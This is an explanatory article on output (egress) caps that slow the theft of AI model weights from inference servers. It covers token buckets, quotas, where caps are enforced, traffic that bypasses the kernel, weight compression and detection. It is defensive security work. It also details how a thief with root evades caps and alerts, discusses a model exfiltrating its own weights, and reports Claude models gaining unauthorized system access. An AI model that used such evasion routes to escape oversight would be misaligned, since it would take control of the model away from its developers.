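# Enforcing output limits on AI inference servers from outside the host

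## Why the limit must sit outside the server it limits

An AI language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn input into text. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's monitoring and safeguards. The developer cannot lock the weights away, because every server that answers customers' requests needs a copy in memory.

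In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described weights as "multi-terabyte". A terabyte is a trillion bytes. The text that a model produces is small by comparison. A page of English takes up about three kilobytes, so two terabytes of weights take up as much space as about 670 million pages. An inference server, which runs a finished model to answer requests, can therefore do much of its work while sending out data far more slowly than its network connection allows.

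An output cap limits egress, the data that leaves a server or a protected group of servers. The limit can be a rate (bytes per second), a volume (bytes per day) or both. The enforcer is the component that counts outgoing data and delays or drops whatever exceeds the cap. It can run inside the server or on separate equipment, and this choice strongly affects whether the cap still works after a break-in.

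### How a cap slows a theft

The basic formula is a division:

time to steal = bytes to be moved ÷ bytes per second the thief can send

If a server holds two terabytes of weights and has a connection of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second, a thief using the full connection can copy the weights in 160 seconds. With a cap of one megabyte per second, the same copy takes about 23 days, and with a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, it takes about 231 days. A cap on total volume also slows the copy, which would take 200 days at ten gigabytes a day.

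The rate in the formula is the thief's rate, which can be lower or higher than the cap. Customers' responses use up part of the allowance, so a thief who does not want to disrupt the service can use only what is left. A thief who controls many servers may get much more. A hundred servers with separate allowances of one megabyte per second can together release two terabytes in under six hours.

A cap also does little to protect small secrets. At one megabyte per second, an attacker can copy out 100 megabytes of source code in under two minutes and a file of passwords almost immediately.

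### From a blog post to a draft standard

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a detailed case for such caps in Redwood Research's 2024 *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, though without presenting the idea as new. Greenblatt proposed limiting the total data that inference servers upload so tightly that an attacker who had completely taken over those servers still could not get the weights out.

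Whether such a limit leaves room for paying customers depends on how much text the model generates over its lifetime, relative to its number of parameters (individual weights). Greenblatt estimated this from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. They suggest training on about twenty tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. If a lab expected to run its best model on vastly more text than it had trained on, it would usually do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expected the model to process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer than in training. Many of the tokens processed in use are prompts, the model's input, which never need to leave the data centre.

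Greenblatt then suggested shrinking the output itself. An inner data centre would hold the strong model, and an outer one would deal with users. Both would hold a weaker model that the developer had trained to imitate the strong one and could accept losing. The inner centre would compress each answer by arithmetic coding, which uses very few bits for tokens the weaker model predicts well, and the outer centre would restore the text with its own copy of the weaker model. Greenblatt was "radically uncertain" but thought a hundredfold compression, to about 0.1 bits per token, was plausible.

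Whether a lifetime cap on output can rule out a full copy of the weights depends on how many tokens the model generates. Suppose it generates twenty tokens per parameter over its lifetime. At 0.1 bits per token, that is two bits of output per parameter. If the developer stores each parameter in eight bits, the total output is a quarter of the size of the weights, and a cap could rule out a full copy. With a hundred times as many tokens, the output is 25 times the size of the weights, and a cap can't guarantee this. Greenblatt called this ratio the main source of uncertainty and expected the scheme to work less well for cheaper models that developers build for heavy use.

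Even in the unfavourable case, a thief who wants to use a large share of the permitted traffic must either invent a great deal of fake traffic over a long period or hide data inside real answers, which customers read and may find odd. Greenblatt guessed that there was about a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply prevent any theft short of a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance that serious effort on them would give a useful line of defence. Greenblatt disclaimed security expertise, and labs hold the usage figures that would improve these guesses.

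The main dispute over caps in general is how long the size advantage will last. A thief can compress the weights before sending them, which Brown and colleagues have studied, and operators face pressure to raise the cap as inference volumes grow.

Anthropic put a version of the idea into practice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter rules for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls around the environments that hold the company's model weights. Anthropic singled these out as experimental among more than 100 new security controls. It did not claim that its limits were already low enough, but it expected to reach, over time, rates at which a thief could hardly finish before someone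 noticed, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems", according to the accompanying announcement. Anthropic also reported that setting any limit at all required its staff to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved detection and response.

Anthropic's cap gives defenders time to detect a theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, aims for a stronger limit, one that should hold even if nobody detects the theft. Its rules are meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. (SL5 is short for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report.) The draft puts all systems with direct access to protected weights in an isolated subnetwork, the Weight Enclave, and requires hardware to enforce the limit on outbound data. It assumes that models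 are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and requires other controls where they are not.

The SL5 cap is also easier to apply than a cap on a public service, because the enclave sits inside a larger network with no outside connections. Traffic across the enclave's boundary serves the developer's own research and internal use, and never reaches a customer directly. The draft drew on people from several labs. Its acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole document.

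Anthropic has kept its egress controls since then but has disclosed little about their strength. Its February 2026 risk report described them as "network-level restrictions" that make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect, but gave neither the rate nor the device that enforces it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report, egress limits were still among ten listed controls, but Anthropic had redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the caps have a known gap. The same report gave reasons to expect more attempts at theft. Anthropic is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic closes off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

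Anthropic has also moved hesitantly toward isolating its inference servers. *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, lists two candidate projects: a small simulation of isolated networks with a few limited remote connections, and a pilot in which even researchers would reach models only through a programming interface and never handle raw weights. The pilot's arrangement would suit a low cap, because fewer people would have a legitimate reason to move weights in bulk. In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October 19, 2026 it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that training of the next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, primarily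 to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

### The attacker

In the threat model for an external cap, an attacker already has root (full administrative control of the operating system) on at least one GPU server that holds the weights. The attacker does not yet control the network devices beyond that server or the accounts of the people who administer them.

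This attacker may be an outside intruder, an insider with legitimate access, or the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat, although their first draft contains no measures specific to it. Recent incidents make this possibility less remote. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were being evaluated without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration had given them internet access. The cases are evidence that models can get into systems without permission, but not that a model has tried to steal its own weights.

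The threat model here is more demanding than the one behind ASL-3. Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and also "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An employee with root on an inference server is such an insider, so Anthropic's use of egress controls does not prove that its present limits would stop that person.

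A cap inside the server fails against an attacker with root access. Linux, the operating system on most GPU servers, can hold outgoing traffic to a chosen rate, but an attacker with root can raise that rate, delete the rule or replace the software that applies it. The attacker can also falsify the counters and logs in which an administrator would look for the change. The rule still restrains ordinary programs and catches accidents. An enforcer on separate equipment does not accept commands from the server's root account, so the attacker has to break into something else before lifting the cap.

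The word "yet" in the threat model matters because an intruder who has taken one server will look for a way into the next system. An external cap is only as effective as that further break-in is difficult. If one administrator's password opens both the server and the network device that limits it, the second break-in takes almost no extra effort.

Some harms are outside the threat model. A cap does not stop a person from carrying a storage drive out of the building, or an attacker from running the model on the captured server and sending out only the answers. Redwood Research judged that such unmonitored use is probably much less bad than losing the weights, but could still cause serious trouble.

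### The path of a response

An enforcer could sit at any of several points along an answer's route to the customer. GPUs compute the answer token by token and pass it to the host, meaning the server's main processors, operating system and software. The host turns the tokens into text, splits the text into packets and queues them for sending. A cap in the operating system acts at this point, where anyone with root access can tamper with it.

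The packets then pass through the network interface card (NIC), which connects the server to a network. Some NICs can limit traffic in their own hardware, but the host often controls their settings. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. It sits in the same chassis as the host, but if the operator has blocked the host from configuring the card, the DPU can apply a limit that the host's root account cannot change.

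A cable runs from the card to the top-of-rack switch, which connects the servers in a rack to the network. This switch is the first device outside the server that can enforce the limit. It can count the traffic arriving from each server and drop any excess. The operator can also choose a link whose maximum hardware speed is the limit, so that no rule is needed.

The traffic then reaches a gateway, a separate machine that all requests to and responses from the inference servers pass through. Unlike a switch, which handles packets, a gateway can work with whole requests and responses, so it can measure the size of each response, attribute it to a particular customer and block data that isn't a response to any request. From the gateway, responses travel over the internet to the customer.

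All of this concerns the front-end network, which carries requests and responses between the servers and the outside. Large GPU servers usually have a second network, the back-end fabric, which links GPUs in different servers at very high speed. Customers' answers do not need to leave through the back-end fabric, and a cap on the front-end network does not count the fabric's traffic. A thief could therefore use the fabric to move weights from a capped server to one whose outbound traffic is less restricted.

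Each network device also has a data plane and a management plane. The data plane forwards, counts and drops traffic, and it enforces the cap. The management plane consists of the interfaces, accounts and networks through which administrators configure the device, including the cap. An attacker can raise the cap by logging in to the management plane, but not by sending packets through the device.

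Servers also have a management route through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board that powers, monitors and reconfigures the machine independently of its operating system. The BMC often has its own network port. An attacker who takes it over may gain access to the management network, and may also find a way to send data out without going through the NIC.

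## How a cap is counted and what it allows

Engineers usually enforce a rate limit with the token bucket, an algorithm in which a sender spends credits to send data and receives new credits at a steady rate. The credits are the "tokens" of the name, and they have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a language model produces. The operator chooses two numbers: the refill rate r, in bytes per second, and the burst size b, which is the most credits the bucket can hold. With one credit per byte, the enforcer works as follows:

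1. It starts with a full bucket of b credits.
2. It adds r credits every second and discards any that do not fit.
3. When a packet of S bytes arrives, it checks whether the bucket holds at least S credits.
4. If so, it forwards the packet and removes S credits.
5. If not, the packet exceeds the cap, and the enforcer either drops it or holds it until enough credits have arrived.

Suppose r is one megabyte per second and b is five megabytes. A server that has been idle can send five megabytes at once, but then has to keep to one megabyte per second, so it can send at most 65 megabytes in the first minute. The general limit is

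bytes sent in time t ≤ r·t + b

Every byte the server sends uses up one credit. The bucket held at most b credits when the period began, and r·t more arrived during it, so the server cannot have sent more than b + r·t bytes. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives a formal proof. The internet standard *Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, 1997) states the rule for "all time periods", so a thief cannot exceed the limit by choosing when to start.

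*Diffserv Informal Management Model* (Bernet, 2002) describes a looser test that some devices apply. If the bucket holds any credits, a whole packet may pass, and the device deducts the shortfall from future credits. This raises the limit by at most one packet.

An operator can also pass traffic through two buckets in a row. One limits the peak with a high rate and a small burst size, and the other limits the long-term average with a low rate and a large burst size. Customers then get quick answers at busy moments, while total traffic over a day stays much lower than the peak rate would allow.

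### Policing, shaping and quotas

*An Architecture for Differentiated Services* (Blake, 1998) defines policing as dropping the packets that exceed the limit, and shaping as delaying them. Policing is simpler to build because the device does not have to store packets. Shaping disrupts customers less, because their answers arrive late instead of losing packets, but it needs memory for a queue. When the queue is full, a shaper has to drop packets too.

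The standards also allow a response to excess traffic that would defeat a security cap. Under Shenker's default rule, devices treat excess packets as "best effort" traffic, which they still deliver when the network has room. That is reasonable for sharing a network fairly, but an operator who wants to slow a theft must make sure the device discards or holds the excess.

A cumulative quota does not refill. The *Quotas* page of the wiki for nftables, the packet filter built into Linux, describes a quota as a threshold in bytes and a running count. A rule can accept traffic until the count passes the threshold and block it from then on.

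Only the quota limits the total a thief can steal, however long the theft lasts. A device that polices or shapes traffic to one megabyte per second still lets a thief send about 2.6 terabytes in 30 days. A quota of 100 gigabytes stops the thief at that amount, whether it takes a day or a year to reach. This works only if the device keeps its count the whole time, and some devices lose the count when they restart.

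A public service cannot run on a quota that never renews, because customers would eventually use up the quota. If the quota renews daily, the thief gets a new allowance every day, and the quota becomes a rate limit averaged over a day. It is still useful, because the operator can set it near the service's normal daily traffic, while a limit on bytes per second has to leave room for the busiest moments.

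### Averaging windows

The effect of a rate limit depends on the period over which the device averages. In Bernet's example, a meter set to 120 kilobits per second with a window of 100 milliseconds accepts a packet only if the total for the last 100 milliseconds stays within 12 kilobits. A limit of one megabyte per second lets a server send one megabyte at once if the window is one second, but 86 gigabytes at once if the window is a day. If the daily count resets at midnight, a thief can use one day's allowance just before the reset and the next day's just after it.

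Averaging can also hide bursts of traffic from defenders. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype that measures traffic between GPU servers, so that an outside inspector could check that a company is running models and not training them. Their software sampled the network counters every 15 seconds, and they plotted five-minute averages. Training traffic appeared as a flat line of about two gigabytes per second, although it consists of rapid bursts near the link's full speed.

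A five-minute average was good enough to tell training from inference, but it would be too slow to stop a theft. The servers had a 100-gigabit-per-second link, which can carry 671 gigabytes in 54 seconds, so an alarm based on that average might go off only after the weights had left. The enforcer itself therefore has to count every packet as it passes.

### A worked example

The figure of 671 gigabytes is the size of DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, at one byte per parameter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used this model to estimate how much traffic inference needs. They took a node of 72 GPUs, which here counts as one server, and assumed that each GPU produces 10,000 tokens per second. They described measured speeds as around that level or lower, so the figure is closer to a peak than to an average. At two bytes per token, the node needs

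72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1,440,000 bytes per second

or 1.44 megabytes per second. If the operator sets the cap at exactly this rate, a thief who takes the node's whole allowance needs 5.4 days to copy the weights. A thief who takes the allowances of ten nodes needs about 13 hours.

A thief who took a node's whole allowance would need 5.4 days and would cut off all the node's customers, which somebody should notice in that time. Taking only 1% of the allowance, or 14.4 kilobytes per second, would lengthen the theft to 539 days, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. But taking 1% from each of a thousand nodes would shorten it to 13 hours, and none of those nodes would look much busier than usual.

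Refill rates and burst sizes both add up across servers, so N servers with refill rate r and burst size b can together send as much as one server with rate N·r and burst size N·b. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which an intruder takes over 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Each server would have to send 67 megabytes, which takes 47 seconds at the capped rate. If the burst size is 67 megabytes or more, the intruder does not have to wait.

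Two bytes per token is also an optimistic assumption. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes up to 17 bits, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), so two bytes is about right for the content alone. But network devices count whole packets, and an ordinary internet packet has at least 40 bytes of headers. If the node sends every token in its own packet, it needs about 30 megabytes per second. A thief under that cap would fill each packet with weights and finish in a little over six hours.

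The operator therefore has a security reason to pack answers tightly. In a proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggested combining about 128 requests in one message and sending around ten tokens of each at a time. Another option is to count tokens instead of bytes at a gateway, but a limit across many gateways then depends on a shared counter.

Other kinds of traffic require a higher cap. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin generated images at one request every two seconds, traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, far more than for text at the same rate. Loading a model onto the GPUs exceeded their limit of one megabyte per second because the weights had to cross the network. A cap on outgoing data would not stop a GPU server from receiving weights, but it would apply to the machine that stores and sends them. That machine must either be exempt from the cap, which a thief could exploit,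 or be inside the protected group.

### What compression does to the example

The example assumes that the thief sends the weights at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much smaller a thief could make them. They model a thief who controls the inference server but has to hide the data in normal-looking answers to accounts that the thief also controls:

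days to steal = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction that remains after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

Brown and colleagues assume a model of about GPT-4's size, with 1.8 trillion parameters and 3.6 terabytes of weights. The thief has up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use up to a tenth of each answer to carry weights. If every user receives ten pages of text a day, the thief gets 600 megabytes a day and needs 6,000 days to copy the full set. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts this to 188 days. If users also receive one image a day, the compressed copy takes less than four days, and with half an hour of speech as well, it takes under five hours.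 For this reason, Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model's servers from those that assemble images and audio, so that the model's link carries little more than text.

Brown and colleagues' main contribution is their compression method. Developers need compressed models to run efficiently, which limits how much they can compress them. A thief can compress a model further, because a damaged copy can be repaired later. The method split each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a shared table. It then did the same to the remaining error, up to four times. After unpacking the weights, the researchers briefly trained the model to restore its abilities.

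This worked well on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the repaired model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair used one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Random weights given the same training scored no better than chance, so the abilities came from the compressed copy. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

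The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though its repair was much shorter. Brown and colleagues assessed their most extreme result, 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, only by how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and did not run full evaluations of that model. Larger models were easier to compress by this measure, so a defender should not assume that frontier models are safe from the method.

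The study's compression ratios are relative to 16-bit weights. The example uses eight bits per parameter, so the thief gets only half the stated reduction in size. Compression described as 16-fold makes the 671 gigabytes eight times smaller, and 100-fold compression, the top of the range in the study's abstract, makes them 50 times smaller.

| Allowance the thief takes | Full weights (671 GB) | 16-fold compression (84 GB) | 100-fold compression (13 GB) |
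|---|---|---|---|
| All of one node's | 5.4 days | 16 hours | 2.6 hours |
| All of ten nodes' | 13 hours | 1.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| 1% of one node's | 539 days | 67 days | 11 days |

The 84-gigabyte copy is smaller than the 124 gigabytes that one node may send in a day. If the operator capped only the daily volume, a thief with a 100-gigabit-per-second link could send the whole copy in about seven seconds, so the operator also needs to cap the peak rate.

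Defenders can do little to stop a thief from compressing the model. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3–10%. It is safer to choose a cap that assumes the thief will take a compressed copy.

### Growing traffic

The most serious objection to caps on public services is that the operator cannot set them below what customers use, and customers use more every year. Rinberg's post estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text per day and that a frontier model's weights are about the same size, so an attacker could steal the weights in a day under a cap set at normal traffic.

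One reply is that no single site sends all that text, so each can have its own, lower cap. A commenter on the post did the calculation for Google, which was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month by July 2025. If a tenth of those were output, at two bytes each, Google was sending about seven terabytes a day. Split evenly over ten data centres, that is about 700 gigabytes a day from each.

Dividing the traffic among data centres helps, but only by a fixed factor. If traffic kept doubling every two months, growth would cancel a tenfold reduction in about seven months. After allowing for growth, the commenter estimated one to ten terabytes for both a data centre's daily output and a model's weights, and the post's author largely agreed. On those figures, a site's daily output is again about the size of a model. The reply also depends on the thief being confined to one site, because an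 intruder at ten sites can use ten caps.

Operators can also compress the answers, as Greenblatt proposed in 2024. Rinberg and colleagues have since tested this on real text. They reduced chatbot answers to about 9% of their original size, without losing anything, by adapting a small model to the subject of each conversation. Asking the model to rewrite its answers to maths and coding problems concisely before compression reduced them to about 3%. Their most extreme method sends only ten yes-or-no answers from a strong model to a weak one, which uses them to correct its own attempt. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks but only 7–38% on harder ones, so it cannot yet replace ordinary responses. With the first two methods, the one day in Rinberg's estimate becomes ten to twenty days. The gain in the 671-gigabyte example would be smaller, because two bytes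 per token is already more compact than plain text.

### A shared budget and detection

A cap set at peak load leaves much of its allowance unused, because servers are not always busy. Suppose ten of the nodes in the example average half their peak load. Their separate caps allow a total of 1,244 gigabytes a day, and customers use 622. A thief can take the other 622 gigabytes a day without delaying anyone's answers for long, and will have the full weights in just over a day.

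A fleet-wide budget of 700 gigabytes a day, on top of the caps on each node, leaves the thief only 78 gigabytes a day, so the full copy takes almost nine days. The budget also works as an alarm, because the ten nodes should not use it up on a normal day. For the alarm to work, the budget has to cover every server that holds the weights, or a thief will spread the theft over servers that it does not count.

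Even so, the unused part of the budget grows with the fleet. With a thousand nodes in the same proportions, it is 7.8 terabytes a day, enough to copy the whole model in about two hours. The operator can forecast a large fleet's traffic more accurately and set a tighter margin, but a busy service's budget will still be many times the size of the model. A budget that large can only delay a theft, so somebody has to notice the theft in time.

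The value of the delay depends on the chance of detection. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection per day and T is the number of days. They assume p is 0.1%, which gives a nine-day theft a 99% chance of success. If p were 20%, the chance of success would be about 13%. The formula treats p as fixed, although a thief who sends more data per day is probably easier to notice.

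One way to raise p is to check the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that a separate server rerun a small random sample of requests with the same random seed. More than 98% of the tokens should match, so a compromised server can hide little data in its choice of words. The method limits hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the channel could otherwise carry, which makes a theft through answers take over 200 times as long. The guarantee holds only if the intruder doesn't control the checking server. It also doesn't cover weights that leave by another route, such as a developer's laptop.

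## Rate limiting in the host's own software

The cheapest place for a token bucket is the inference server itself, because the operating system already includes one. An operator can also set a limit in the program that serves the model or, if the server runs virtual machines, in the hypervisor. The protection this gives depends on which privileges an intruder needs to change the limit and whether outgoing data can bypass it.

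### Limits in the serving program and the kernel

A serving program can cap its own output, for example by limiting how many tokens each customer receives per minute. Anyone who controls the program or its configuration can change the limit, including an intruder who broke in through that program. The limit also has no effect on other programs, such as a copying tool that the intruder starts.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, can limit every program that sends data through it. Red Hat's *Linux traffic control* explains that the kernel queues outgoing packets before the network card transmits them. The Linux manual's *tc-tbf(8)* page describes a token bucket, which limits how fast packets leave this queue. When the limit is set high, the token bucket may exceed it for a few milliseconds but keeps to it on average. That is enough to slow a theft that takes days.

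Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities, which the Linux manual lists in *capabilities(7)*. A program needs CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability for network administration, to raise or delete the kernel's rate limit. The same capability lets the program erase part of the evidence by clearing the network driver's statistics.

Administrators can also load small programs, called eBPF programs, into a running kernel. Kubernetes manages containers, which are packaged programs that share the host's kernel, in groups of one or more called pods. Cilium, a networking tool for Kubernetes, uses eBPF to limit how fast each pod sends data. Its *Bandwidth Manager* gives each packet an earliest departure time and holds it until then. In the documentation's example, a pod with a limit of 10 megabits per second sent data at 9.6 megabits per second.

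Loading eBPF programs on the server requires CAP_BPF or the much broader CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and programs that handle network traffic usually need CAP_NET_ADMIN as well. But the operator sets Cilium's limit in the pod's configuration, so anyone with permission to create pods can choose a different limit without logging in to the server. Each copy of a pod also gets its own allowance. Cilium stops enforcing the limit on a pod's traffic if the operator also applies application-level rules to that traffic.

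An operator can withhold these capabilities from a container, so that even a program running as root inside it cannot change the limit. A program running as root on the host still can, because it bypasses the kernel's permission checks and can load new code into the kernel.

### Traffic that bypasses the kernel

Kernel limits don't apply to traffic that avoids the kernel's queue. Many data centres send such traffic using remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards copy data directly between two servers' memories. *Harmonic* (Lou, Kong and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement that RDMA accounts for more than 70% of the traffic in Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

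A program that uses RDMA first asks the kernel's driver to set up a connection and register an area of memory. It then puts its requests in a queue that the network card can read and notifies the card, which fetches the data from memory and sends it. The kernel takes no part in these transfers, so its token bucket does not count them. Lou and colleagues conclude that system software is "not a viable rate limit enforcement point" for RDMA.

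DPDK, a set of libraries for fast packet processing, usually detaches the network card from the kernel and lets a program operate it directly, so the program's packets don't pass through the kernel's queue.

An intruder may not even need root to get past the kernel's limit. If the operator has given a container access to RDMA, a program inside it can send data that the limit does not cover. *RDNet* (You, Seo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious container could open 1,017 RDMA connections, after which the receiving server could accept no more. The requests were invisible to the kernels on both sides.

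Their remedy attaches an eBPF program to each RDMA call outside the kernel and blocks unauthorized calls, with less than 5% overhead. It assumes that the host's kernel is trustworthy, so it can restrain a compromised container but not an attacker with root on the host. In *CoRD*, Planeta, Bierbaum and colleagues (2025) instead route RDMA back through the kernel and argue that fast networking does not require bypassing it. This gives the operating system more control over RDMA traffic, but an attacker with root still controls the operating system.

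### Root in a virtual machine and root on bare metal

A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines, each with its own operating system, on one physical server. An attacker with root access inside a virtual machine controls that machine's kernel but not the hypervisor, so a rate limit enforced in the hypervisor still applies. To remove the limit, the attacker has to break out of the virtual machine or take over an account that administers the hypervisor.

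Red Hat's *Using Quality of Service (QoS) policies to manage data traffic* describes such a limit in OpenStack, a system for running private clouds. An administrator attaches a bandwidth limit to a virtual machine's network port, and OpenStack drops traffic above the limit. Configuring the service requires administrator rights over the cluster, which root access inside the virtual machine does not provide.

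Many virtual machines get direct access to a slice of the network card through SR-IOV, which makes them faster. Their RDMA traffic bypasses the hypervisor's software too, as Lou and colleagues point out. The hypervisor can still set a limit, but the card has to apply it. In older OpenStack documentation on OpenDev, these limits are in megabits per second, so the lowest whole-number setting is 125 kilobytes per second, too high for a cap of 100. Red Hat says OpenStack's SR-IOV drivers ignore the burst setting, so the operator can't choose the burst size.

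Many GPU servers have no hypervisor. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, runs Kubernetes on "bare metal", directly on the physical machine. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds, explains that nearly all of CoreWeave's customers use whole machines, so the company doesn't need to divide them. Customers also avoid the performance loss from virtualization.

The security drawback of bare metal is that no software remains between root and the hardware. According to Lou and colleagues, the customer controls the network drivers and can even modify the card's firmware. An ordinary network card's rate limits do not replace the hypervisor, because the host's administrator can set them to unlimited through the driver, as NVIDIA's *Quality of Service (QoS)* documents. CoreWeave has moved isolation and firewalling onto a DPU instead.

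Providers can rent out undivided machines without using bare metal, though. SemiAnalysis notes that two competitors, Nebius and Crusoe, do this, keeping a virtualization layer for its other benefits. A developer that rents servers from several companies may therefore have a hypervisor limit at some sites but not others.

### A prototype on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a prototype to tell training from inference. It shows that host software can measure a lot but that its reports prove little. The prototype ran on two servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs. A small program on each server sent its 15-second readings to a central database, and an alerting tool compared them with set thresholds.

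In one comparison, training sent an average of about one gigabyte per second between the servers, while inference spread over both servers sent about ten kilobytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a hard cap of one megabyte per second, which would leave room even for the peaks from image generation. They tested alerts but did not enforce the cap.

They also tried to evade the alerts with DiLoCo, a training method in which servers work separately and exchange results only occasionally. Exchanging results every 500 steps cut total traffic from more than ten terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above the alert threshold.

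Sarbakysh and Moskvin show that ordinary tools can measure a server's traffic with little effort, which is useful against weight theft. They estimate that an engineering team could deploy simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. Their figure of ten kilobytes per second measures traffic between two lightly loaded servers. A busy service sends far more to its customers, so the figure is not a guide for setting an output cap.

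The cap is less effective against theft than against large-scale training. Training has to exchange data continually, so a cap that makes it a hundred times slower makes it impractical. A thief needs to send the weights only once and can do so slowly. The 100 gigabytes in the DiLoCo test is very little for a training run, but it is more than the 84-gigabyte compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1 in the worked example above. Another of the prototype's alerts goes off when traffic exceeds two gigabytes in an hour. A thief who stayed just below that level could copy the full 671-gigabyte model in 14 days.

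Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the software-only version of their monitor "trivially spoofable" because the company under inspection runs it on its own hardware and controls everything it reports. An intruder with root access to an inference server has the same control, and could spoof the monitor just as easily while stealing weights. The monitor also covered only the main network card and the connections inside each server, not management networks.

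### What host limits are still good for

Host limits work well against mistakes, such as a backup job that starts copying the wrong directory to an outside server. Nobody is trying to get around the limit, and it gives staff time to notice the mistake.

Rate limits in the kernel also hinder intruders who don't have root. Someone who breaks into a serving program in a restricted container has to find another weakness before they can change the kernel's limit, which takes time and may trigger an alarm. The limit provides this protection only if the operator hasn't given the container a way to bypass the kernel.

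Host software can give more specific early warnings than network equipment because it can identify the program and user account behind a connection, while a switch normally has only network addresses and packet contents. If the host immediately sends its counts and configuration changes to a separate log server, an intruder who later gains root on the host cannot erase the records already there. Once the host has reported that somebody removed a limit, its later alerts may be unreliable.

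The host's count is also useful for checking an outside one. Suppose a host reports that it sent 40 gigabytes in a day, but the switch counted 60. The other 20 may be RDMA traffic that the kernel did not count, or the host's report may be false. If the host's figure is higher, data may have left through a link that the switch doesn't cover, or the switch's counter may have failed. The operator has to allow for small differences, because the two may count packet headers differently. Matching counts do not rule out theft, since an intruder can report the stolen bytes accurately and label them as customers' answers.

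### Whether attestation can rescue a host limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest strengthening their monitor with remote attestation, in which a computer proves to another machine what software it is running. Servers usually do this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs measurements.

*TPMSpy* (2026) distinguishes two ways of protecting a computer's startup. Verified boot checks the signature on each piece of software before running it. Measured boot records what ran, so that another machine can check it later, but does not stop malicious firmware from taking control. Before each component starts, the one before it computes its hash (a short digital fingerprint) and sends it to the TPM, which updates a register:

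new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

Software cannot set the register back to an earlier value without a restart, so a malicious component cannot erase the record of its own start. To check the server, a verifier on another machine sends a random number. The TPM signs this number together with the register values, and the verifier compares the register values with those it expects. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

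These boot-time checks can detect a kernel that an intruder has altered on disk to remove the limit at the next restart, but they don't detect when someone with root access removes the limit after startup. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that boot-time attestation confirms that the system was clean "when the workload started". It therefore recommends attestation that continues while the system runs. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review, sets out requirements for this approach.

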